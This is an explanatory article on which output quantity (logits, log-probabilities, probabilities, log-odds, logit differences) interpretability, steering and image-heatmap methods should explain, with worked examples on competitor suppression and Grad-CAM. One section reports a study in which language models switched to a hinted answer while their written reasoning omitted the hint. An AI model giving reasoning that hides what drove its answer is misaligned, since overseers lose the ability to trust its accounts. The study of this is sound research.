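# Logits, log-probabilities or probabilities: which output quantity interpretability and steering methods should explain

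## What are logits, log-probabilities and probabilities?

Logits, log-probabilities and probabilities are three ways to express how strongly a neural network favours each of its possible outputs. A language model reads text and gives a raw score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the software that runs the model uses those probabilities to pick the next token. Many image classifiers also use softmax to turn logits into probabilities, but for classes such as "cat" and "bus" instead of tokens.

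Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produced its output, and steering research tries to change the output by intervening on the model's internals. Both usually need a single number to explain or change, called the readout here, such as the probability or the logit of "Rome". The choice of readout matters because each token's probability depends on the logits of all the tokens, so a part of the model can seem important under one readout and unimportant under another.

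### The quantities and their formulas

Imagine a model with only three tokens in its vocabulary. After some prompt, it gives "Rome" a logit of 2, "Paris" a logit of 1 and "London" a logit of 0. Write $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$. The softmax raises the constant $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and they sum to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.665 for Rome, 0.245 for Paris and 0.090 for London.

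The natural logarithm of that sum is the normaliser, $A = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which comes to 2.408 in the example. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula then gives a very simple expression for the log-probability:

$$\log p_i = z_i - A$$

For Rome this is 2 − 2.408 = −0.408. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write the softmax in this form, subtracting a log-normaliser from a score and exponentiating the result. The log-normaliser $A$ is computed from every token's logit, so each probability depends on every logit (softmax coupling). Rome's probability can therefore rise just because Paris's logit fell.

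Log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, compare the target (the output under study) with all its competitors at once. Rome has probability 0.665 against 0.335 for the other two together, a ratio of 1.987, so its log-odds are 0.687. This equals Rome's logit minus a normaliser that covers only the competitors, $2 - \log(e^1 + e^0) = 2 - 1.313$. The word "logit" means log-odds in statistics but the raw score in machine learning, and the two can differ widely when there are more than two outputs.

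The logit difference compares the target with one chosen competitor, as in $z_{\text{Rome}} - z_{\text{Paris}} = 1$. Both log-probabilities subtract the same normaliser, which cancels, so the logit difference equals the difference of the log-probabilities, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. London's logit does not affect this difference. But the researcher has to choose the competitor, and the same Rome logit gives a difference of 2 against London.

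The last quantity is the centred logit, $z_i - \bar{z}$, where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit over the vocabulary. The average here is 1, so the centred logits are 1, 0 and −1.

| Quantity | Formula | Rome | Paris | London | Rome, after adding 10 to every logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $z_i$ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Probability | $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
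| Log-probability | $z_i - A$ | −0.408 | −1.408 | −2.408 | −0.408 |
| Log-odds | $\log[p_i/(1-p_i)]$ | 0.687 | −1.127 | −2.313 | 0.687 |
| Logit difference from Paris | $z_i - z_{\text{Paris}}$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Centred logit | $z_i - \bar{z}$ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

(The last two rows agree only because Paris happens to sit exactly at the average.)

### A raw logit has an arbitrary zero

The table's final column shows the effect of changing the three logits to 12, 11 and 10. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^c$, and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. Probability, log-probability, log-odds, logit difference and centred logit all stay the same. Only the raw logits and the normaliser change, each by 10.

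So we can't infer anything about the prediction from Rome having a logit of 12 unless we also know the other logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe logits as having no absolute scale, although only their zero point is arbitrary. The gaps between logits strongly affect the probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises Rome's probability from 0.665 to 0.867.

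Real models have this freedom too. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix with one row per token, and subtracting the same vector from every row shifts all the logits by a common amount. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) did this to seven models. In six of them, the predictions changed by a KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) of only about one billionth. The seventh, Google's Gemma 4, passes each raw score through a curve that flattens at the extremes before applying the softmax. Shifting the scores before the curve does change the predictions, so they had to add a correction that undoes the shift just before that step.

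The same experiments show that the arbitrary zero matters when a procedure handles logits or their weights one at a time. Kadav and colleagues rounded the output matrix of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to four bits per number, both as released and after a well-chosen shift that left the unrounded model's predictions unchanged. The rounded model's divergence from the original was 1.23 without the shift and 0.35 with it. An interpretability method that reads raw logits can go wrong in a similar way. If a component adds 5 to all three logits in the Rome example, the method credits it with 5 units of "Rome", even though the component hasn't changed the prediction.

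The usual way to set a zero point for logits is to centre them. TransformerLens, a library many interpretability researchers use to inspect language models, used to centre the output matrix by default. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes that this step leaves the softmax unchanged. Version 4.0.0 of the library, from September 2026, dropped the default, so raw logits from older and newer code may have different zero points.

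People outside a company often cannot see its model's logits. Commercial interfaces usually return log-probabilities instead, as Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. The logits' original zero point cannot be recovered from these, but it does not affect the prediction. Every log-probability is a logit minus the same normaliser, so centring the log-probabilities gives the centred logits. In the example, −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408 average to −1.408, and subtracting that average gives 1, 0 and −1. Centring requires log-probabilities for the full vocabulary, but the difference between two logits can be computed from the log-probabilities of those two tokens alone.

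### Contributions add up in logits

Although logits have an arbitrary zero and probabilities don't, people still explain logits because of how a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes its output.

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each position in the text. The model's main components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Each component reads the residual stream and adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of all previous layers' outputs and the original embedding (the vector that stands for the input token). At the end, the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, maps the final vector to logits.

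Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and then summing. Leaving the final normalisation aside for a moment, Rome's logit is therefore

$$z_{\text{Rome}} = \sum_c x_c \cdot u_{\text{Rome}}$$

where $x_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added and $u_{\text{Rome}}$ is the unembedding vector for Rome. Each term is one component's share. Ferrando and colleagues describe reading off these shares under its usual name, direct logit attribution. The same trick works for a logit difference: take a component's share of Rome's logit and subtract its share of Paris's. A component that lifts both equally then scores zero.

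Probabilities don't split up like this. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to Rome's logit, while Paris stays at 1 and London at 0. What the head is worth in probability depends on what the rest of the model has already done:

| Rome's logit without the head | Probability of Rome, before and after | Gain in log-probability | Gain in log-odds or logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.2% → 1.3% | 1.99 | 2 |
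| 0 | 21% → 67% | 1.14 | 2 |
| 4 | 94% → 99% | 0.06 | 2 |

The head added 2 to Rome's logit each time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) also warn, in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The log-probability follows the logit closely while Rome is unlikely, then barely changes as Rome nears certainty, an effect called saturation. Log-odds and logit difference rise by 2 each time, though for log-odds this holds only because the head didn't change the competitors' logits.

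Dividing credit between components is awkward for the same reason. Suppose two heads each add 1 to Rome's logit, which starts at 2. The head counted first raises Rome's probability by 18 percentage points and the other raises it by 9, but nothing in the model determines which to count first. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that logits and logit differences are closer to what happens inside a transformer and call them the more natural unit. They add that this is not a strict requirement, since some components react to what earlier ones have written.

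Before the unembedding, most transformers apply a final layer normalisation that rescales the residual stream, typically by dividing it by its standard deviation. This divisor depends on all the components together. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis because, they argue, it can be merged into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. In practice, researchers fix the divisor at its value from the actual run, so the components' shares still sum to the actual logit (with a fixed bias term in some models).

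Freezing the divisor makes it harder to predict what would happen if a component were absent. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019. For each attention head, they compared its share of the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream and let the divisor adjust. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true effect. When they fine-tuned a version of the model without layer normalisation, the error fell to exactly zero. An error as large as 49% is a reason to be careful about reading a logit share as a causal effect, but not a reason to prefer probabilities, which pass through the same normalisation and then through the softmax.

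### The methods that need a readout

Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the things that contributed to it, which can be the tokens of the prompt, the components of the model, or the texts in its training data.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the first, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher saves its activations. In the second, it processes "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If the third run's output moves towards "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

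Steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In the notation of Park and colleagues, the standard method replaces an activation $\lambda_0$ with $\lambda_0 + t\beta$, where $\beta$ is the direction of a concept and $t$ sets the strength.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a complete answer and returns one score for the answer's quality. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that score well.

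Much of the evidence on readouts comes from one kind of sentence, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object, while John is the subject. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced it and traced GPT-2 small's behaviour on the task to 26 attention heads. The task suits this work because the correct answer and the obvious wrong answer, "John", are each a single token, so it is clear which two logits to compare in a logit difference. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task on the same model.

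Wang and colleagues reported that, over 100,000 such sentences, the mean logit difference between the right name and the wrong one was 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Yet the mean probability of the right name was only 49%. In a single sentence with exactly those average values, Mary would be about 35 times as likely as John, whose probability would be around 1.4%, and roughly half of the total probability would go to words that are neither name ("the" would also be a sensible continuation). Mary's log-odds would be −0.04, which is nearly even odds. A researcher studying how GPT-2 small tells the two names apart would therefore look at the logit difference, but would need the probability to know whether the model will write "Mary" next.

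## How can suppressing a competitor pass for evidence for the target?

A component can make a model more likely to write "Rome" either by raising Rome's logit or by lowering the logits of Paris and London, which is called competitor suppression. Someone looking for what supports the answer "Rome" can therefore find a component that only lowers Paris's logit. How much credit that component gets depends on which output quantity is measured.

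### How strongly each readout responds to a competitor

Suppose Paris's logit changes slightly while Rome's and London's stay put. Write $t$ for the target and $j$ for the competitor. The competitor's logit affects the target's probability only through the normaliser, which changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial z_j} = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = p_j$$

As a competitor's logit $z_j$ rises, the log-normaliser $A$ rises at a rate equal to the competitor's probability, $p_j$. The target's log-probability is $z_t - A$, so it changes at the rate $-p_j$. The target's probability is the exponential of its log-probability, so by the chain rule it changes at the rate $-p_t p_j$. The target's log-odds subtract from $z_t$ a normaliser that covers only the competitors, so they change at the rate $-p_j/(1-p_t)$, where the fraction is the competitor's share of the probability that the target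 doesn't have. The target's raw logit $z_t$ doesn't change.

The table gives the rates at the baseline logits of 2, 1 and 0, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

| Readout for Rome | Response to a competitor's logit | Paris | London | Response to Rome's own logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw logit | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-probability | $-p_j$ | −0.245 | −0.090 | 0.335 |
| Probability | $-p_t p_j$ | −0.163 | −0.060 | 0.223 |
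| Log-odds | $-p_j/(1-p_t)$ | −0.731 | −0.269 | 1 |
| Logit difference from Paris | $-1$ for Paris, $0$ for others | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Centred logit | $-1/V$ | −0.333 | −0.333 | 0.667 |

Lowering a competitor's logit raises the target's log-probability in proportion to the competitor's probability. Lowering Paris raises it almost three times as much as lowering London, and lowering a token the model would never write does not raise it at all. The gain in the target's probability follows the same pattern, but it also shrinks when the target is unlikely.

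When the model is nearly certain of the target, cutting a competitor's logit raises the target's log-odds much faster than its log-probability. If Rome has 99% of the probability and Paris 0.9%, a small cut in Paris's logit raises Rome's log-probability at a rate of only 0.009, but its log-odds at a rate of 0.9. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same contrast for training losses. As the model becomes confident, the factor $1-p_t$ shrinks the gradient of the log-probability but not that of the log-odds.

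In every row but the first, the last three numbers sum to zero, because adding the same amount to all three logits leaves these readouts unchanged. So any readout that ignores the arbitrary zero and rises with the target's logit must also rise when some competitor's logit falls. The raw logit is the only readout in the table that no competitor's logit affects, but it depends on the arbitrary zero.

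### Five components on the three-token example

Small rates only go so far, so here are five components that make larger changes, each acting alone on the baseline.

| Component | New logits (Rome, Paris, London) | Probability of Rome (baseline 0.665) | Change in raw logit | Change in log-probability | Change in log-odds | Change in logit difference from Paris | Change in centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
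| A: adds 1 to Rome | 3, 1, 0 | 0.844 | +1 | +0.238 | +1 | +1 | +0.667 |
| B: takes 3 from Paris | 2, −2, 0 | 0.867 | 0 | +0.265 | +1.186 | +3 | +1 |
| C: adds 1 to every token | 3, 2, 1 | 0.665 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: takes 0.5 from Rome and 3 from Paris | 1.5, −2, 0 | 0.798 | −0.5 | +0.182 | +0.686 | +2.5 | +0.667 |
| E: adds 1 to Rome and 4 to London | 3, 1, 4 | 0.259 | +1 | −0.941 | −1.735 | +1 | −0.667 |

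A, C and E get the same score on the raw logit, although C leaves Rome's probability unchanged and E cuts it from 67% to 26%. B scores zero and D scores negative, although both make Rome more likely. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) avoids the raw logit in its tests of token attribution partly because a target's logit can move in the opposite direction to its probability, as in D and E. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows a practical counterpart to C, in which adding the same quantity to all of an image classifier's logits can change its heatmaps but not its output.

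Probability, log-probability and log-odds all rank the components B, A, D, C, E. For one target on one prompt they always give the same order, because each is an increasing function of the other two. They correctly show each component's effect on the prediction. But B ranks above A without changing Rome's logit, and D scores well despite lowering it. Heimersheim and Nanda list this as a flaw of the log-probability, under the name "inhibition". The score can rise because the answer's logit rose or because other top logits fell, and it is hard to tell which.

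Measured by the logit difference from Paris, B scores three times as high as A, and E scores the same as A even though E makes London the most likely answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of another false positive in activation patching, where the wrong answer often starts with a high probability. A patch that only damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's probability and can raise the logit difference. They advise checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately.

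Centring correctly gives C a score of zero and E a negative score. But it gives A and D the same score, 0.667, even though one raised Rome's logit and the other lowered it. This happens mostly because the vocabulary is tiny, and the problem takes a different form in a large one.

### Suppression in real models

Trained language models contain many components like B. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) classified neurons by how they change the logits when they fire. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and leave most others roughly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a set of related tokens, such as those containing an open parenthesis. Partition neurons split the vocabulary, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. The paper speculates that suppression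 neurons fire when a token from their set is plausible but not certain to come next.

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found that suppression neurons were densest in the final layers of all the models it examined, where they outnumbered prediction neurons. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applied the same classification to newer models, including looped ones, which run one block of layers several times. It found suppression neurons in these models too, mostly in the closing layers that run only once.

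The classification depends on which tokens a neuron pushes up or down, so it doesn't measure how much of a given answer's probability comes from suppression. Suppression also doesn't always favour the top answer. In some models, such as Pythia, predictions become less certain in the last layers, and *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* suggests that suppression neurons may be reducing the confidence of overconfident predictions.

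A method that explains only the target's logit can miss these components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) traces a target's logit back through the model to score every attention head and neuron. The scores were tested on the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by zeroing out the components and restoring them in order of score. The right name's probability rose above 140% of its usual level with about 0.001% of the components restored, then fell as components that lowered it were restored.

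Overall, the method scored 86.9 on this task, while a simple baseline that ranks attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. Jantsch and colleagues attribute the late fall, which lowered the method's score, partly to approximation errors and partly to explaining logits, which misses gains from suppressed competitors. They don't separate the two causes, so the result is only weak evidence about how much suppression matters.

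Making the scores add up to a probability doesn't solve the problem either. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting answers that stray from their source documents, measures how much a layer's attention heads jointly change the target's probability. It then divides that change among the heads in proportion to the exponential of each head's push on the target's logit. If A, B and C were the heads of one layer, they would jointly raise Rome's probability by 28.1 percentage points. A would get 11.9 points, B 4.4 and C 11.9. B would get no more than a head that did nothing, and C would get as much as A even though its push has no effect on the prediction.

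### The output alone cannot separate support from suppression

A component that subtracts 1 from both Paris and London gives logits of 2, 0 and −1 for Rome, Paris and London. These are A's logits of 3, 1 and 0 with 1 subtracted from each, so the probabilities are identical. Lowering every competitor by 1 therefore has the same effect on the probabilities as raising the target by 1. Similarly, adding 3 to Rome and London gives 5, 1 and 3, which produces the same distribution as B's logits of 2, −2 and 0. Whether a component supported Rome or suppressed its competitors thus depends on which logits we hold fixed.

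Microbiologists have the same problem, because DNA sequencing measures each species' share of a sample, not its number of cells. *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames* (Morton, Marotz and colleagues, 2019) describes a sample with two species in equal numbers that later has twice as much of the first as of the second. The new shares could have arisen because the first species quadrupled while the second doubled, because the first stayed constant while the second halved, or because both shrank but the second shrank more.

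Morton and colleagues also tested this on saliva from before and after people brushed their teeth. As a share of all bacteria, *Actinomyces* increased significantly after brushing (p = 0.002). Cell counts showed that the total number of bacteria had dropped, and that *Actinomyces* had also declined, but less than *Haemophilus*. The logarithm of the ratio of *Actinomyces* to *Haemophilus* was the same whether calculated from shares or counts, just as the difference between two logits is the same as the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities.

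Unlike a bacterial count, which a machine can measure, logits have no true zero, so the researcher has to choose the reference for a language model.

One option is to measure Rome's logit against a fixed set of reference tokens that the component should not affect. *ADAPT*, a method for finding which microbes changed, relies on a proof that shares are enough to recover each species' true proportional change, provided that we know some set of species did not change. The result for logits depends on which reference we choose. Relative to London, B leaves Rome unchanged and lowers Paris by 3, but relative to Paris, it raises both Rome and London by 3. E raises Rome by 1 relative to Paris and lowers it by 3 relative to London. How to choose a reference is an open question in biology too, according to *Visualizing ’omic feature rankings and log-ratios using Qurro*, which warns that unstated differences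 in reference can make findings irreproducible.

The centred logit subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Lowering one competitor by 3 lowers that average by $3/V$, so the target's centred logit rises by $3/V$. B therefore gets a credit of 1 with three tokens, but would get only 0.00006 with 50,000. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) recommended this kind of centring for classifiers so that a neuron that contributes equally to every class gets a score of zero.

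How much suppression counts depends heavily on the number of classes. With two, the centred logit is half the logit difference, so suppressing the competitor counts exactly as much as supporting the target. With 200 bird species, Wang and Wang (2022) found in *Why Not Other Classes?* that subtracting the average logit of the other classes gave almost the same heatmap as the raw logit. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) replicated this result in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*.

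A large vocabulary doesn't make the average a safe reference, though, because some components move thousands of tokens at once. Suppose a partition neuron lowers the logits of half the tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary by 1, and the model was never going to write any of those tokens. The average logit falls by 0.5, so Rome's centred logit rises by 0.5, but the prediction stays the same. *Zero is not absence* gives a similar example with six bacterial species. Three of them keep exactly the same share of the sample, but all three change relative to the geometric mean of the six, which corresponds to the average logit.

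The log-probability avoids this particular problem. For small changes, Rome's log-probability changes by the change in its logit minus the average change in all the vocabulary's logits, weighted by each token's probability. Tokens the model is very unlikely to write have almost no weight, but probable competitors have a lot, which is why B gets credit.

### Is it a mistake to credit suppression?

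Treating B as evidence for Rome is a mistake if we want to know what supports Rome. B raises the log-probabilities of Rome and London by the same amount, 0.265, because both subtract the same normaliser. It would therefore look like equally good evidence for London. B would not help someone find where a model stores the location of the Colosseum, perhaps to edit it. Heimersheim and Nanda add that raising an answer and lowering its competitors probably involve different mechanisms, which may be better tracked separately.

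But if we want to know why the model answered Rome and not something else, B deserves its credit, because Paris was Rome's main competitor and B nearly eliminated it. Similarly, a negative flu test makes a cold more likely, even though the test doesn't look for a cold.

Statistics has a name for this idea. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) defines the weight of evidence that an observation $e$ gives to a hypothesis $h$ as

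$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

This equals the change in the log-odds of $h$ on learning $e$. It can be large because $e$ fits $h$ well or because $e$ fits the alternatives badly, and the definition doesn't distinguish these cases. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) argues that explanations in this form suit people because they already talk about evidence for and against, and cites findings from cognitive neuroscience that log-odds are a natural unit in human thinking.

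The same framework can also compare a hypothesis with one alternative at a time, which I think removes much of the disagreement.

 In log-odds, B counts 1.19 for Rome against everything else, 3 against Paris alone and 0 against London alone. All three numbers are correct, and they answer different questions. (Weight of evidence applies to observations, and a part of a network isn't one, so this is an analogy.)

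Wang and Wang favour the contrastive reading. They argue that people who ask why a classifier chose a class usually also want to know why it didn't choose the others. To answer this, Wang and Wang weight the competitors' explanations by probability and subtract them from the target's. For gradient-based heatmaps, this amounts to explaining the probability itself. But explanations of the logit were better at locating the object in the image, so they conclude that the choice between logit and probability should depend on the purpose.

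### An experiment that measured the alternatives separately

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, looked at both sides of such a shift in chain-of-thought reasoning, the text a model writes before its final answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong or at least different answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured option A, while others put the answer in the prompt's metadata or marked it with black squares. Models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, and Zaman and Srivastava asked whether that reasoning still helped cause the switch.

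They separated the hint's direct and indirect effects. For the direct effect, they added the hint to the question but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out of the question but inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. In both cases, they measured the change in the hinted option's probability and the change in the other options' total probability.

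The main tests used three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two Llama models and a Gemma) on three question sets. With the professor hint, the inserted reasoning had a statistically significant effect on the hinted option in every case. It also significantly affected the other options, where some direct effects were indistinguishable from zero. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect more often for lowering the alternatives than for raising the hinted option. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that reasoning can shift a prediction by making the alternatives less likely, as well as by making the hinted answer more likely.

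One of their examples shows how this might work. Asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs, a model first reasoned that the path must be complete, and answered "closed". After a hint towards "open", it left out the step that had supported "closed", wrote instead that the path must be "unobstructed", and answered "open".

They repeated the tests on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, using two of the question sets. The indirect effect was again larger than the direct one in several cases, particularly for lowering the alternatives. Qwen differed under the metadata hint, where the inserted reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

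These results show that the alternatives lost probability, but not that their logits fell. Component A cuts Paris's probability from 24% to 11% without changing Paris's logit, and reasoning that only boosted the hinted option would lower the alternatives' probabilities in the same way. If the answer options held all the probability, the hinted option's gain would equal the others' total loss, so any difference between the two measures must come from probability on tokens that aren't answer options. To test for suppression, one would need to compare each option's logit with the logits of a fixed set of other tokens.

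### How to report the two changes separately

A researcher with access to the full output can avoid much of the confusion by reporting two numbers instead of one:

1. Run the model with and without the component, and save the logits or log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary.
2. Centre both sets by subtracting their averages.
3. Record the change in the target's centred logit.
4. Compute the normaliser from each set of centred logits, and record its change.
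5. Subtract the second change from the first. The result should equal the change in the target's log-probability.

The table applies this to the five components in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where all tokens except the three cities have negligible probability. The last two columns use a normaliser that leaves out the target, as the log-odds do.

| Component | Change in target's centred logit | Change in normaliser | Change in log-probability | Change in competitors' normaliser | Change in log-odds |
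|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.762 | +0.238 | 0 | +1 |
| B | 0 | −0.265 | +0.265 | −1.186 | +1.186 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.682 | +0.182 | −1.186 | +0.686 |
| E | +1 | +1.941 | −0.941 | +2.735 | −1.735 |

A and B have similar effects on Rome's log-probability, but the first two columns show that A raised Rome's logit and B did not. D lowered Rome's logit, and Rome became more likely only because the normaliser fell further. In A's row, the normaliser rises by 0.762 because the sum includes Rome's own logit, not because A helped any competitor. Leaving Rome out of the sum brings that change to zero, so the competitors' normaliser measures suppression better.

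The partition neuron from earlier would raise the centred logit and either normaliser by 0.5, without changing the log-probability or log-odds. Cancelling changes like these suggest that the vocabulary average has moved. It is then worth repeating the calculation with a fixed set of reference tokens and stating which tokens they are.

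## Should an image heatmap explain the score before or after the softmax?

A heatmap marks the parts of a picture that led a classifier towards a chosen class, such as "tiger cat". Most heatmap methods start from that class's logit (before the softmax) or its probability (after it), and the two can produce quite different maps for the same network.

The case for the logit goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. To generate an image showing a network's representation of a class, they started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels to raise the class's score. They chose the logit because raising the probability "can be achieved by minimising the scores of other classes". They also tried the probability, but it produced less clear images.

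This argument was about generated images, where the procedure can change any pixel to lower the scores of competing classes. A heatmap explains a fixed photograph, but Simonyan and colleagues used the logit for their heatmaps too, without a separate argument, and most later methods did the same.

### Three ways to make a heatmap

The simplest heatmap shows the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, or how fast the score changes as that pixel changes. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels.

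Grad-CAM works at a late layer of the network, where the picture has become a stack of coarse grids called activation maps. Each grid records where some feature appears. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class's score with respect to every cell of a grid, averages over the cells to get one weight per grid, and adds up the weighted grids:

$$E_c = \sum_i w_i A^i, \qquad w_i = \text{average over cells of } \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^i}$$

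Here $A^i$ is the $i$-th activation map, $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $E_c$ is the heatmap. The last steps set negative values to zero (ReLU) and stretch the result over the photograph. Grad-CAM normally uses the logit, but some implementations use the probability, as Lerma and Lucas found in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023).

Integrated gradients compares the picture $x$ with a reference picture $x'$, often plain black. It moves gradually from one to the other and adds up the gradients along the way. The credit for pixel $i$ is

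$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)\, da$$

where $f$ is the chosen score. The credits of all the pixels sum to the difference in score between the two pictures, so choosing the logit or the probability also decides what total the method divides up.

### Grad-CAM on a probability subtracts the competitors' maps

The two kinds of Grad-CAM map have an exact relationship, which Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives. The chain rule gives the probability's gradient as

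$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^i} = p_c(1-p_c)\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^i} - p_c\sum_{k \neq c} p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^i}$$

The competitors' probabilities sum to $1-p_c$, so we can replace that factor with $\sum_{k\neq c} p_k$ and pair each competitor's gradient with the target's:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A^i} = p_c\sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A^i}\right)$$

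Grad-CAM averages these gradients and uses them as weights in a sum. Both steps are linear, so the maps combine in the same way as the gradients:

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

The maps on the right side of the identity are ordinary logit maps. Before the ReLU, a probability map is therefore a weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit map and each competitor's.

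With only two classes, this becomes $p_c(1-p_c)(E_c - E_k)$. Cai's example is a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, classified by ResNet-18, a standard image network. When the target is "tiger cat", Grad-CAM on the logit also highlights the dog, while Grad-CAM on the probability does not. Some made-up values show how this can happen if those are the only two classes:

| Part of the picture | Logit map for cat | Logit map for boxer | Probability map for cat, at 60% | Probability map for cat, at 99% |
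|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.0069 |
| Boxer | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.120 | −0.0050 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The dog raises the cat's logit a little, perhaps because both animals have fur, but it raises the boxer's logit more. The subtraction therefore makes the dog's value negative, and the ReLU removes it. Before the ReLU, the probability map for "boxer" has the same values with the signs reversed.

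The drawback, as Simonyan and colleagues feared, is that the map highlights a patch as evidence for the cat even if the patch only lowers the boxer's logit. The map also leaves out anything that supports both classes equally, such as the background here.

### Why probability maps fade

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.24 when the cat's probability is 60% and 0.0099 when it is 99%. With more classes, the weights $p_c p_k$ still sum to $p_c(1-p_c)$, so the map fades as $p_c$ approaches 1. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classifies a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not.

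Fading alone shouldn't matter much, because software usually rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which would make the two right-hand columns of the table look the same. Rounding is a bigger problem, because networks often use 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about $1 - 6\times10^{-8}$. The axolotl's probability therefore rounds to exactly 1, so the computed value of $1-p_c$ is zero and the target's own map drops out of the calculation.

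We can avoid this by dividing out the factor that fades:

$$\frac{E_c^{\text{post}}}{p_c(1-p_c)} = E_c - \sum_{k\neq c}\frac{p_k}{1-p_c}E_k$$

The right-hand side is both the Grad-CAM map of the log-odds and Wang and Wang's contrastive map. Software can calculate the weights $p_k/(1-p_c)$ by applying a softmax to the competitors' logits alone, which avoids subtracting a rounded probability from 1.

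For Grad-CAM, or any method linear in a gradient taken at the photograph itself, the log-probability map is the log-odds map multiplied by $1-p_c$. Probability, log-probability and log-odds therefore give the same picture after rescaling, apart from rounding errors.

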